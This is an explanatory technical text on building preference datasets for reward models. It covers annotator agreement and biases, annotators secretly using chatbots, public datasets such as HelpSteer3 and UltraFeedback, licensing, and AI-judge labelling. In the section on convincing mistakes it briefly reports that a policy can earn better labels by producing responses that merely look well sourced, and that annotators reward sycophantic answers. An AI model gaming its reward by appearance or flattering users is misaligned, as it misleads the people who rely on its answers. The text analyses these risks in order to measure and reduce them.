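People agree much more often when they talk through their disagreements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of the increase is surely people giving way to each other, but some must come from one person pointing out an error the other had missed.

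A data company then usually delivers comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert says a typical small contract lasts six weeks, with the first weeks spent refining the instructions. He expects teams to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. This schedule only works if the team can train on each batch as it arrives. Otherwise, the team may spend the last weeks paying people to compare responses from a model it no longer trusts.

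Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. The first had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, as Meta added annotators and they became faster. About 45% of the comparisons came in the last three weeks. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of responses from its latest models. It set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. The annotators wrote simple prompts at first and harder ones later.

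The labels became harder to give as the model improved, and over the 14 batches annotators rated more pairs nearly equal and fewer clearly different. Meta attributes this to both responses being of equally high quality, which is plausible, but annotators would give the same ratings if they could no longer spot the remaining mistakes. Only a check by people with more expertise could distinguish between the two explanations.

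Anthropic collected comparisons in three phases. In the first, it collected 86,000 comparisons of responses from an early model. In the second, it collected 54,000 using responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16. In the third, which lasted about five weeks, it collected 22,000 using models it retrained roughly weekly. Anthropic notes that its workers probably also improved during the project, which makes it harder to tell how much of the later progress came from the updated models.

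HelpSteer3's responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and two different models answered each prompt.

### Settling disagreements and discarding labels

Each pair in HelpSteer3 received between three and five independent scores, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. NVIDIA then processed them as follows:

1. If any annotator said that neither response was valid, drop the pair.
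2. Keep the three scores closest to each other.
3. If those three differ by more than 2 points, drop the pair.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number. If the result is 0, leave the pair out of reward model training.

Suppose five people give scores of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The three closest scores are 1, 2 and 2, so the final label is 2, meaning that the second response is better. The label does not show that two of the five people preferred the first response.

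Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the finished dataset, which looks far better than other projects' figures, but they acknowledge that it is partly due to the filtering. Keeping the three closest of five scores would make even random scores appear to agree, so the 0.89 is a poor guide to how reliable each annotator is.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's figures show the same effect. When they removed the 10% to 13% of items with the largest disagreements, kappa rose above 0.70 for both methods, even though the annotation itself hadn't changed. Filtering may still be worth doing, because a reward model learns little from pairs that people can't agree on, but a team should report the agreement it measured before filtering.

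Discarding people is harder to justify than discarding pairs. In the summaries project, leaving out the workers with poorer agreement rates did not help.

### How accurate one label is

Annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time in the InstructGPT and WebGPT projects, and 72% of the time in the summaries project. These figures depend on how researchers count ties. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, two people gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs, or 81% if "no preference" counts as agreeing with any verdict.

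Agreement is not the same as accuracy. Suppose every pair has a better response, each annotator finds it with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73% then means that p is about 0.84. If three people vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.93

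Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 16% to 7%, if the assumptions hold.

Some pairs might be harder to judge than others. Suppose instead that 46% of pairs are so clear that everyone gets them right, and that everyone guesses on the other 54%. Two people will again agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but each person is now right only 73% of the time. The majority of three is also right only 73% of the time, because when all three are guessing, their majority is right half the time, just as one person would be.

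In the summaries project, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. The majority's agreement would have been about 78% if the annotators' errors had been independent, and still 72% if they had purely guessed on the hard pairs. This rough test suggests that the errors voting can remove were mostly independent.

This test can't detect errors that the researchers share with the annotators. Suppose the worse response is more attractive to both groups on 10% of pairs, and people otherwise err independently as before. Agreement stays at 73%, but each annotator's true accuracy falls from 84% to 77%, and the majority's falls from 93% to 84%. Even with a hundred annotators per pair, the majority's accuracy wouldn't exceed about 90%.

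If the errors are mostly independent, a team with a fixed number of labels will usually learn more by spreading them over different pairs. A label that is 84% reliable provides about 0.36 bits of information, so three labels on three pairs provide about 1.1 bits, while a majority vote of three on a single pair provides about 0.64. Repeated labels are more useful for checking annotators and for the audit set, where each label has to be right.

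### Errors that annotators share

Lambert lists several systematic biases in human preference data. Annotators tend to favour longer answers and certain formatting, and a response's opening words can influence them too much. He considers the length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct during training than most of the others.

When Meta compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT on factual questions, annotators sometimes preferred Llama 2's answer for its style when both answers were correct. Meta warns that Llama 2's win rate on these questions therefore doesn't measure how often either model makes things up. Training on comparisons where both answers are correct would reward only the better style.

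Pairs of responses that an expert considers equally correct and complete can show whether annotators favour longer or more heavily formatted answers. Separate ratings for correctness and length, like those in HelpSteer3, make such pairs easier to find. Counting how often the longer response wins isn't enough, since longer answers are sometimes better. AI judges also favour long answers, so replacing the annotators with a judge doesn't remove this bias.

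The order of the responses can also affect which one people prefer, but it is easy to randomise. HelpSteer3's average score was −0.003 on its scale from −3 to +3, so overall it barely favoured either position. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. They also graded the first responses slightly higher when they saw each response alone, so the first ones were probably just better.

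**Sycophancy.** People tend to prefer answers that agree with them or flatter them. Lambert points out that this reflects human weaknesses a team may not think to mention in its instructions. The risk is greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as in Anthropic's chats. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether different people should do the two jobs. Separating them makes live conversations impractical, because someone has to choose a reply before the conversation can continue. The labeller also has to guess what the prompt's writer wanted, a problem Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge with customers' prompts. A team can measure the bias by writing two versions of a question that express opposite opinions and checking whether annotators' choices follow the opinion.

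**Convincing mistakes.** Anthropic's workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Anthropic hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking, but clicking on a link is about the easiest check there is, so subtler errors must have got through too. When workers check so little, a policy can get better labels by producing responses that look well sourced.

Annotators need time to check responses. WebGPT's annotators were mostly graduates and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. At that speed, Meta's last weekly batch would have needed more than 1,000 people working full time. HelpSteer3's annotators could use a search engine, and the specialist requirements kept most of them within their own fields. They also skipped many prompts that they couldn't judge reliably. This keeps unreliable labels out of the dataset, but it also leaves out medical and legal advice. Such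 prompts need qualified annotators, or a method that doesn't rely on an annotator's unaided judgment.

A few people can supply a large share of the labels. In WebGPT, the top five of 56 contractors provided about half of the data. InstructGPT's annotators were also a small and unusual group. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American, and three-quarters were under 35. Hiring more people doesn't necessarily make the group more diverse. HelpSteer3 had thousands of annotators, but 85% of those working on general prompts were in the US, the UK or Canada. For code, the largest sources were the US, India and Egypt.

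If the annotators have unusual tastes, the policy learns them, and evaluators from the same pool will then approve of the result. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred its final model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Anthropic advises caution about this finding, and one reason is that the model had trained on crowdworkers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed the problem with their second group of annotators, whose labels they never used for training, but they hired both groups from the same vendors. A stronger test would use people from the intended audience.

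**Secret use of chatbots.** An annotator can work faster by pasting both responses into a chatbot and copying its verdict, which is tempting if the pay is per task. The team then receives AI labels when it has paid for human ones. NVIDIA prohibited the use of language models for HelpSteer3, and both companies that managed its annotators took measures to prevent it. Asking for written reasons may discourage some people, although a chatbot can write those too.

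This kind of cheating can inflate the usual quality figures. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than people did, so a sudden rise in agreement may be a warning sign. A team could also label a sample with popular chatbots and look for annotators whose labels match one chatbot's much more closely than their colleagues' labels do.

### Monitoring and paying annotators

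The usual way to check annotators is to have an expert relabel some of their work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many labels the expert would need to check. Their model assumes that an annotator judges some share of the pairs carefully and answers the rest at random. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal test would need about 100 to 500 labels per annotator to identify careless work reliably, because most of the pairs were close calls, on which careful answers are hard to tell from random ones. The fourth dataset, Skywork, had clearer pairs and needed far fewer labels.

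If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to check a few hundred of them. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling.

Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether their answers match. A careful person should usually repeat a choice, even one that an expert would disagree with. If δ is the small chance that a careful annotator ends up guessing the second time, the two answers match with probability

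1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 5%, a fully careful annotator repeats 97.5% of choices, while one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 88%. About 70 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart, with an error rate of roughly 5% in each direction. If the fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 73% of the time, then under the same model the other agrees about 68% of the time, and telling them apart takes around 1,000 checks.

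This method only measures consistency. Someone who always picks the longer response will pass easily, and someone who copies a chatbot's answers may too. It needs an audit set alongside it to catch systematic errors.

How workers are paid also matters. Anthropic found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, though Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. WebGPT's annotators were also paid by the hour. When workers pointed out that one type of model was slow to reply, Anthropic raised the pay for using it.

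Liu and colleagues mathematically analyse bonuses for annotators when the company can't observe how careful they are and has to base the bonus on n checked labels. They measure how far the company's payoff falls short of what it would get if it could observe carefulness. With an all-or-nothing bonus for passing a threshold, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). With a bonus that rises steadily with the score, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best rate any contract can achieve. Checking four times as many labels would cut the shortfall to a quarter with the steady bonus, but only to a little under half with the all-or-nothing one.

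This favours the steady bonus when a company checks many labels. But in the model, annotators can raise their score only by taking more care. In practice, a bonus for agreeing with an expert also rewards guessing what the expert will say, and a bonus for consistency rewards following a simple rule.

### Users as annotators

Companies can also collect preferences from their users. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two responses and asks which one they prefer, and many other services have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up applies to a single response, so it doesn't form a comparison by itself.

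Users know what they meant by their question, and often know more about the subject than a hired annotator would. But they have no particular reason to choose carefully. The company can't easily ask them to label the same pair twice, and it isn't practical to have experts check millions of private questions.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two responses from different models, one of them known to be better. Attentive users should choose the better model's response more often, while users who click at random should choose it half the time. If attentive people prefer the better model on a share μ of prompts, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

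1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If a fully attentive user picks the better model 70% of the time, a half-attentive one picks it 60% of the time. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then scores each user, so that the company can train only on labels from attentive ones. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models they trained.

The method needs many labels from each user. When μ is 70%, telling a fully attentive user from a random clicker takes about 60 comparisons for an error rate of about 5% in each direction. People who see only an occasional comparison will take a long time to provide that many.

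The company also has to know μ in advance. A user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 60%, or only 20% attentive if μ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. With 50 comparisons, though, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, which is large compared with the 10-point gap between 60% and the 50% expected from random picks.

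The simplest form of the method also assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A careful user who prefers short answers may often choose the model that most people consider worse, and the algorithm will then treat that user as inattentive and filter out their choices along with careless clicks. To correct for this, Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

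## Reusing public comparison datasets

A team without the money or time to collect labels can download comparisons that others have published. The table lists the main datasets in rough order of release. Most are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Prompts | Responses | Labels | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 160,000 training comparisons | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | The same crowdworkers | MIT |
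| Stanford Human Preferences | 2023 | 385,000 comparisons | Reddit posts | Reddit comments | Reddit votes | No open licence |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | About 10,000 conversation trees | Volunteers | Volunteers | Volunteers | Apache 2.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | About 64,000 prompts, 4 responses each | Public instruction datasets | 17 models | GPT-4 | MIT |
| Nectar | 2023 | 183,000 prompts, 7 responses each | Public datasets and chat logs | Several models | GPT-4 | Apache 2.0 |
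| PRISM | 2024 | About 8,000 conversations | 1,500 people from 75 countries | 21 models | The same people | CC BY for people's text, CC BY-NC for models' |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | About 10,700 prompts, 2 responses each | Mostly logged chats | Mostly NVIDIA's models | Paid annotators | CC BY |
| Skywork-Reward-80K | 2024 | About 80,000 comparisons | Earlier public sets | Mostly models | People, AI judges and reward models | Depends on the source |
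| Tülu 3 mixture | 2024 | 273,000 comparisons | Public datasets and new prompts | Many models, including Tülu's own | Mostly GPT-4o | ODC-BY, with model makers' terms |
| Arena sets | 2024–25 | 55,000, 100,000 and 140,000 votes | Visitors to the Arena website | Commercial and open models | The same visitors | Newer sets: CC BY for prompts, model makers' terms for responses |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | Mostly logged chats | 17 models | Paid annotators | CC BY |
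| UltraMix | 2025 | 190,000 comparisons | Five earlier sets | Many models | The original labels, checked by a reward model | Depends on the source |

The MIT, Apache 2.0, CC BY and ODC-BY licences allow commercial use as long as the user keeps the required notices or credits, but CC BY-NC does not allow it.

Dataset sizes are hard to compare because a single ranking can be counted as many comparisons. For Nectar, GPT-4 made 183,000 rankings of seven responses each. Each ranking contains 21 pairs, so Nectar's publishers could report 3.8 million comparisons.

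### Whose preferences the labels record

Many of the preferences in public datasets come from an AI judge. GPT-4 or GPT-4o supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, Nectar and most of the Tülu 3 mixture. A team that trains on these datasets adopts the preferences of a judge it didn't choose, prompted with instructions the team may never have read.

Combining datasets makes it harder to identify who or what judged each comparison. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pooled 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of them contained prompts or responses written by language models. They also found that 16 of the top 20 open reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, shared a base model or had very similar training data. Agreement between two such models about a response is weak evidence that they are right.

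### Checking the labels with a reward model

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, November 2025) audited five datasets that developers often use for DPO: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, the Tülu 3 mixture, ORPO and Code-Preference-Pairs. ORPO is a mixture of 44,000 comparisons. Code-Preference-Pairs has about 55,000 pairs, each containing working code and the same code with bugs added.

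They scored both responses in each pair with FsfairX, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. In four of the datasets, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The share was higher in the code dataset, perhaps because a bug is easier to identify than a slightly worse answer.

This doesn't mean that 20% to 30% of the labels are wrong, because FsfairX makes many mistakes itself. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it agreed with only 63% of Arena users' votes. Its training data also included UltraFeedback, so it isn't an independent check on that dataset. Some pairs also have no right answer. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

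Liu and colleagues tested how far to trust a reward model when it disagrees with a public preference label. They used two older open reward models to check the labels, then asked people to judge a sample of the pairs. When a reward model agreed with the label, people also agreed 69% to 72% of the time. When it disagreed, people sided with the reward model only 57% to 61% of the time.

Suppose a reward model disagrees with 25 of 100 labels, and the lower figures apply. People would then agree with about 62 of the original 100 labels. If the team drops the 25 disputed pairs, people would agree with 69% of the remaining labels. If it keeps those pairs and reverses their labels, people would agree with 66% of the full set. Dropping the pairs is therefore better, but the reward model agreed with about 23 of the 38 bad labels, and both methods leave those in the dataset unchanged.

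Djuhera and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on each of the five datasets, with and without the disputed pairs. Dropping those pairs raised the average score over 14 benchmarks for every dataset, by between 0.5 points for the code pairs and 1.5 points for UltraFeedback.

Before filtering, the Tülu 3 mixture gave the best average score, 54.0, compared with 50.4 for HelpSteer2 and 50.1 for the model before DPO. But the Tülu 3 mixture has about 25 times as many comparisons as HelpSteer2, so the difference in scores is weak evidence of which dataset has better labels.

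The researchers then combined parts of all five datasets into UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 mixture. They tried it on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and all eight scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher than with the Tülu 3 mixture.

### Training one reward model per dataset

Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets and tested it on seven benchmarks. The table shows some of the results. The human preference column measures agreement with Arena users' votes. The correctness column uses questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as maths, code and science. The style column comes from RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the response with better content when the other has a more attractive style.

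| Training data | Human preference | Correctness | Style | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 100,000 votes | 69.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| Arena, 55,000 votes | 67.1 | 64.0 | 55.6 | 62.5 |
| Tülu 2.5 collection | 66.6 | 60.6 | 71.4 | 67.1 |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.4 | 61.8 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Tülu 3 mixture (8B) | 63.9 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| OLMo 2 mixture (1B) | 63.1 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 69.4 |
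| HelpSteer2 | 61.5 | 55.9 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| UltraInteract | 60.0 | 64.4 | 69.8 | 63.5 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness and red-teaming | 41.9 | 49.2 | 56.3 | 44.8 |
| All datasets combined | 65.5 | 63.3 | 70.2 | 68.9 |

The two Arena sets score highest on human preference, but the test votes come from the same website. A reward model trained on Arena votes learns what Arena's visitors like, which may differ from what users at a hospital or bank like. The Arena sets also score poorly on style, which suggests that visitors often vote for the more attractive answer.

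UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems whose solutions a program can check, scores highest on correctness. The smaller Arena set comes second, 3.7 points ahead of the larger one. Both Arena sets contain votes from the same website, so a gap that large is hard to explain, and some of it is probably chance. With one training run per dataset, differences of a point or two mean little. Ten of the 39 datasets have averages between 68.3 and 69.4, which is too close to rank them from this table.

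A model trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9, slightly below the best model trained on a single dataset, so adding more unfiltered public data isn't enough. Liu and colleagues' best model of the same size, trained on a heavily curated version of their pool, averaged 88.6.

The HH-RLHF model agreed with Arena's voters less often than chance. The harmlessness data may have taught it to prefer the evasive replies that crowdworkers tended to reward. This result doesn't cover HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, which other researchers have used successfully.

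HH-RLHF's labels are also hard to predict. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of human and AI labels, reward models trained on the human labels correctly predicted 76% of held-out helpfulness labels and 72% of harmlessness labels. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), Oprea and Bâra trained ten models on HH-RLHF, and all scored below 0.74 ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best reached 0.84 when also given each response's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. This suggests that fairly superficial features explain a good part of the labels.

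As Malik and colleagues' experiments showed, benchmark scores like these are only a rough guide for a team that wants to train a policy.

### Checks before training

A dataset's publisher can license only what it has the right to license. Reddit's users own the comments in Stanford Human Preferences, and the dataset's publishers collected them without a written agreement with Reddit. UltraFeedback's MIT licence doesn't cancel OpenAI's terms for GPT-4's output.

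As of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restricted the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited using Llama 3's outputs to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence allowed this, but required the new model's name to begin with "Llama". Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, which has no such condition.

These terms change, so a team should read the versions in force when it trains and save dated copies. A lawyer can advise on whether the terms bind someone who only downloaded the dataset. A cautious company might exclude every restricted response and label, but it would then have to discard all of UltraFeedback's labels.

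Public comparison datasets also need to be checked for personal information. Liu and colleagues used a language model to scan their 40 million comparisons, and it flagged about 28,000. Most of the more sensitive cases contained indirect details, such as ages or birthdates, or fictional usernames.

**Duplicates.** The Tülu 3 mixture already contains much of UltraFeedback, so a team that combines them will train on many prompts twice. Liu and colleagues removed a record only if the conversation and both responses matched another record exactly. Djuhera and colleagues kept one record per prompt, the one whose chosen response scored highest. Keeping one record per prompt prevents popular prompts from dominating, but it discards usable comparisons when the responses differ. A team should also look for identical pairs with opposite labels, which give the model contradictory training signals.

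**Overlap with evaluation sets.** If test questions appear in the training data, the test no longer measures how well the model handles new questions. Liu and colleagues removed every record that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. About 23% of the records this rule flagged were false alarms, such as matches on common phrases. They then also searched the responses for runs as short as five words and used a language model to filter out the false alarms. Word matching still misses paraphrased or translated questions.

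UltraMix draws on UltraFeedback, which took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. TruthfulQA is also one of the 14 benchmarks Djuhera and colleagues used to evaluate UltraMix, and their recipe has no step for removing such overlaps. With Llama, an early version of UltraMix beat the Tülu 3 mixture by 0.2 points across all 14 benchmarks, but trailed it by 0.1 points when TruthfulQA was excluded. The final version led by 2.1 points, or 1.7 without TruthfulQA.

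Overlap may not be the cause, though. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only code, raised the same Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.2. The final version also keeps its advantage on the other benchmarks. But a team that wants to report a TruthfulQA score should remove the overlapping prompts first.

The simplest check for length bias is to count how often the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. The team can then train a small reward model and measure its accuracy separately on pairs where the longer response was chosen and pairs where the shorter one was. If its accuracy is 85% on the first group and 45% on the second, it has mostly learned to prefer longer responses.

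Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran into this problem with Stanford Human Preferences, in which the preferred comment is the one with more votes. To correct for length, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted which response people preferred from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for responses of equal length. In their summarization experiment, this correction lowered the RLHF policy's win rate over the SFT model from 73% to 61%. With Stanford Human Preferences, they found no meaningful improvement over the SFT model after the correction.

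Replacing Reddit's votes with an AI judge's labels gave the same disappointing result, so the votes can't be the whole explanation. The comments themselves may be the problem, since people on Reddit write very differently from an AI assistant.

A team can balance a dataset by dropping some of the pairs in which the longer response won. If the longer response won in 65 of 100 pairs, dropping 30 of those 65 leaves 35 wins each for longer and shorter responses. This discards almost a third of the data, including some responses that were longer because they were better.

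**Age of the models.** Anthropic's models from 2021 and 2022 wrote the responses in HH-RLHF, and even HelpSteer3's responses come from 2024 models. A 2026 policy may already write better answers than the chosen responses in these datasets. The team can check this by running Sun and colleagues' test for on-policy data against the chosen responses only. If the policy usually wins by a wide margin, the team should keep the prompts and sample new responses.

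Old responses can also contain outdated facts. Some describe the model that wrote them, and a policy trained on these may learn to introduce itself as ChatGPT. Searching for phrases such as "as of my last update" and for the names of AI companies can help find both problems.

**Reading a sample.** Two people should each read about 200 random pairs with the labels hidden, choose the better response in each pair, and then compare their choices with the labels. At two minutes per pair, this takes each person about seven hours. Given how often trained annotators disagree, 70% agreement with the labels would be normal and 55% would be bad. The margin of error at 70% is about 6 percentage points.

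Reading also reveals problems that a percentage can't. Liu and colleagues found conversations in which the user's request was vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. Djuhera and colleagues found code pairs in which the two programs did the same thing and the chosen one just had more comments. A model can learn very little about quality from such pairs.

### An example of filtering

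UltraMix is a useful example because Djuhera and colleagues published each step. They started with about 440,000 comparisons in the five datasets. They used Llama 3.3 70B to rate the quality and difficulty of every prompt, and FsfairX to score the responses. They dropped very easy prompts and then applied three main rules.

Roughly three-quarters of the Tülu 3 mixture passes each rule. If the rules are independent of each other, the numbers work out like this:

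| Rule | Tülu 3 comparisons left |
|---|---|
| None | 273,000 |
| The prompt is good or excellent | 205,000 |
| The chosen response scores higher than the rejected one | 154,000 |
| The chosen response's score is not in the lowest quarter | 115,000 |

This estimate is very close to the 116,000 Tülu 3 comparisons in the first version of UltraMix. The researchers kept only the top fifth of code pairs by score, so that code wouldn't make up too much of the mixture. After they removed duplicates, 170,000 comparisons remained across the five datasets.

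With this version, Llama averaged 54.2, barely above the 54.0 it had reached with the whole Tülu 3 mixture, and it got worse at code and at following precise instructions. The researchers suspected that the filters had removed too many useful examples, so they restored 17,000 comparisons, mainly maths and code, which raised the average to 55.4. Restoring another 3,000 with high-scoring responses to average prompts raised it to 56.0.

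The 20,000 comparisons probably don't account for all of that. The published proportions imply that the final version also has about 17,000 fewer UltraFeedback comparisons than the first and 38,000 more from Tülu 3, so the mixture changed more than the description suggests. Still, filtering the pooled datasets by only one criterion gave worse results than the unfiltered Tülu 3 mixture. The average was 51.7 when filtering by the reward model's scores alone and 53.3 when filtering by prompt quality alone.

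Keeping only the pairs with the largest score gaps can lower performance, even though large gaps work well when a team chooses which responses to pair. When Djuhera and colleagues filtered HelpSteer3 this way, the average fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Dropping only the disputed pairs raised it by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, had similar results with UltraFeedback. They sorted its prompts by the average quality of the four responses and by how much their quality varied. Training on the third of prompts whose responses were consistently good worked much better than training on the third whose responses varied most. Llama 3 8B trained with DPO scored 17.7 on AlpacaEval with the consistently good third, 18.2 with the full dataset, 13.5 with a random third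 and 8.6 with the most varied third. With SimPO, another training method, it scored 25.2 with the consistently good third and 17.5 with the full dataset.

A possible explanation is that filtering a finished dataset by gap also changes which prompts remain, removing those that every model answered well and keeping those on which some models failed badly. Choosing the best and worst of several responses widens the gap without losing any prompts. However, keeping the largest gaps did work in the earlier experiments on long reasoning, so a team should test a filter on a small training run before applying it to the whole dataset.

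### What public data can and can't supply

Public datasets are very useful for research because teams that train on the same comparisons can attribute differences in their results to their methods rather than their annotators. Other researchers can also repeat the experiment, which is rarely possible with a company's private labels.

Public comparison datasets also provide a cheap first baseline. The Tülu 3 mixture raised Llama's average by 3.9 points without any new labels. A team that sees no improvement from it probably has a bug in its training code, and should find that bug before paying annotators.

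The prompts often stay useful longer than the responses. Arena's prompts came from people who wanted to see how different models would answer. Liu and colleagues tried sampling new responses to their public prompts, but couldn't afford to do it for millions of them. A small team could easily afford to do it for 20,000.

Public labels can't cover the mistakes of a policy that didn't exist when the annotators were working. They also don't reflect a particular company's rules about tone or refusals, and they may not cover its users' languages. More than 95% of Liu and colleagues' pool is in English. A published dataset also makes a poor audit set, because the policy or the AI judge may have been trained on its labels. A team therefore has to label its own comparisons for auditing, even if all its training data comes from elsewhere.

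## Having a strong model generate and rank the responses

If published comparisons are too old or too general, a team can keep the prompts and have language models write new responses and label them. Most of the procedure is scripted, so the team can run it again whenever its aims change. Bai and colleagues say they developed Constitutional AI partly to avoid collecting new human labels each time the objective changed.

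### The procedure on one prompt

1. Assemble prompts from users' conversations, public datasets or a language model.
2. Sample about four responses to each prompt from several models, preferably including the policy.
3. Write the judging instructions. These can be criteria with a description of each score, or principles for choosing between two responses.
4. Have the judge score the responses or compare them in pairs.
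5. Repeat the judging with the responses in the opposite order, because judges often favour one position.
6. Discard a pair if the two runs disagree or the scores are nearly equal.
7. Form a chosen and rejected pair from what is left.

Suppose the prompt is a request to explain to a ten-year-old, in two sentences, why the sky is blue. Four models answer, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria. It then scores all the answers again in reverse order. The scores in this table are invented.

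| Response | Following instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Mean, opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and simple | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| B: correct, but five sentences long | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| C: two sentences, but claims the sky reflects the sea | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| D: correct, but mentions "Rayleigh scattering" | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 | 4.75 |

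The judge preferred A to D in the first run and D to A in the second, so the team discards that pair. If the team also requires an average gap of at least 1 point, it drops A over B (0.5) and D over B (0.375). That leaves the three pairs containing C, and the team takes the one with the largest gap, A over C.

Training on this pair should make the policy less likely to give a false explanation. It won't teach the policy to count sentences, because both answers have two. A pair that preferred A to B could have taught that, but B's high marks for truthfulness and honesty outweighed its 2 for following instructions. A team that cares about exact instructions should compare the instruction-following scores separately, or count the sentences with a program.

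Swapping the order of the responses matters most with small judges. Lee and colleagues at Google showed pairs of summaries to a judge in both orders. Their largest model picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs and their smallest on 56%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. They kept these pairs and averaged the judge's probabilities from the two orders. If the judge gives a response a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 65%. With a small judge, averaging avoids discarding more than half of the data, though many of the labels will be close to 50%.

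A team that wants a larger dataset should add prompts before it makes more pairs from the same responses. In a test described in *Tulu 3* (2024), pairing UltraFeedback's four responses to each prompt in more ways increased the dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 comparisons but hardly changed the trained model's average score. Adding prompts improved several scores, and prompts that the model hadn't seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones.

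### Three published designs

Constitutional AI only required the judge to choose between two responses. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade four responses against written standards, and *Tülu 3* adapted that method a year later.

| Design | Judge | What the judge has to do | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | An Anthropic language model | Choose between two responses according to one principle | 182,831 comparisons |
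| UltraFeedback, 2023 | GPT-4 | Score four responses together on four criteria and give reasons | 63,967 prompts |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | GPT-4o | Score four responses on the same four criteria | About 251,500 comparisons |

For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the judge model had to pick the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Its prompt contained the conversation, the principle, a few worked examples and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). The researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to the two letters as the labels. Using many principles produced a more robust reward model than using the same one every time.

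A probability contains more information than a bare choice. If the judge gives A a probability t of being better, the reward model's loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by

log(t / (1 − t))

A label of 60% therefore corresponds to a gap of 0.4 points, 80% to 1.4 points and 99% to 4.6 points. With a label of 100%, the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes. Bai and colleagues found that using probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them all to 0% or 100%.

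They also tried having the judge write out its reasoning first. This pushed almost all of its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best, which in effect kept the judge's choice but ignored its confidence.

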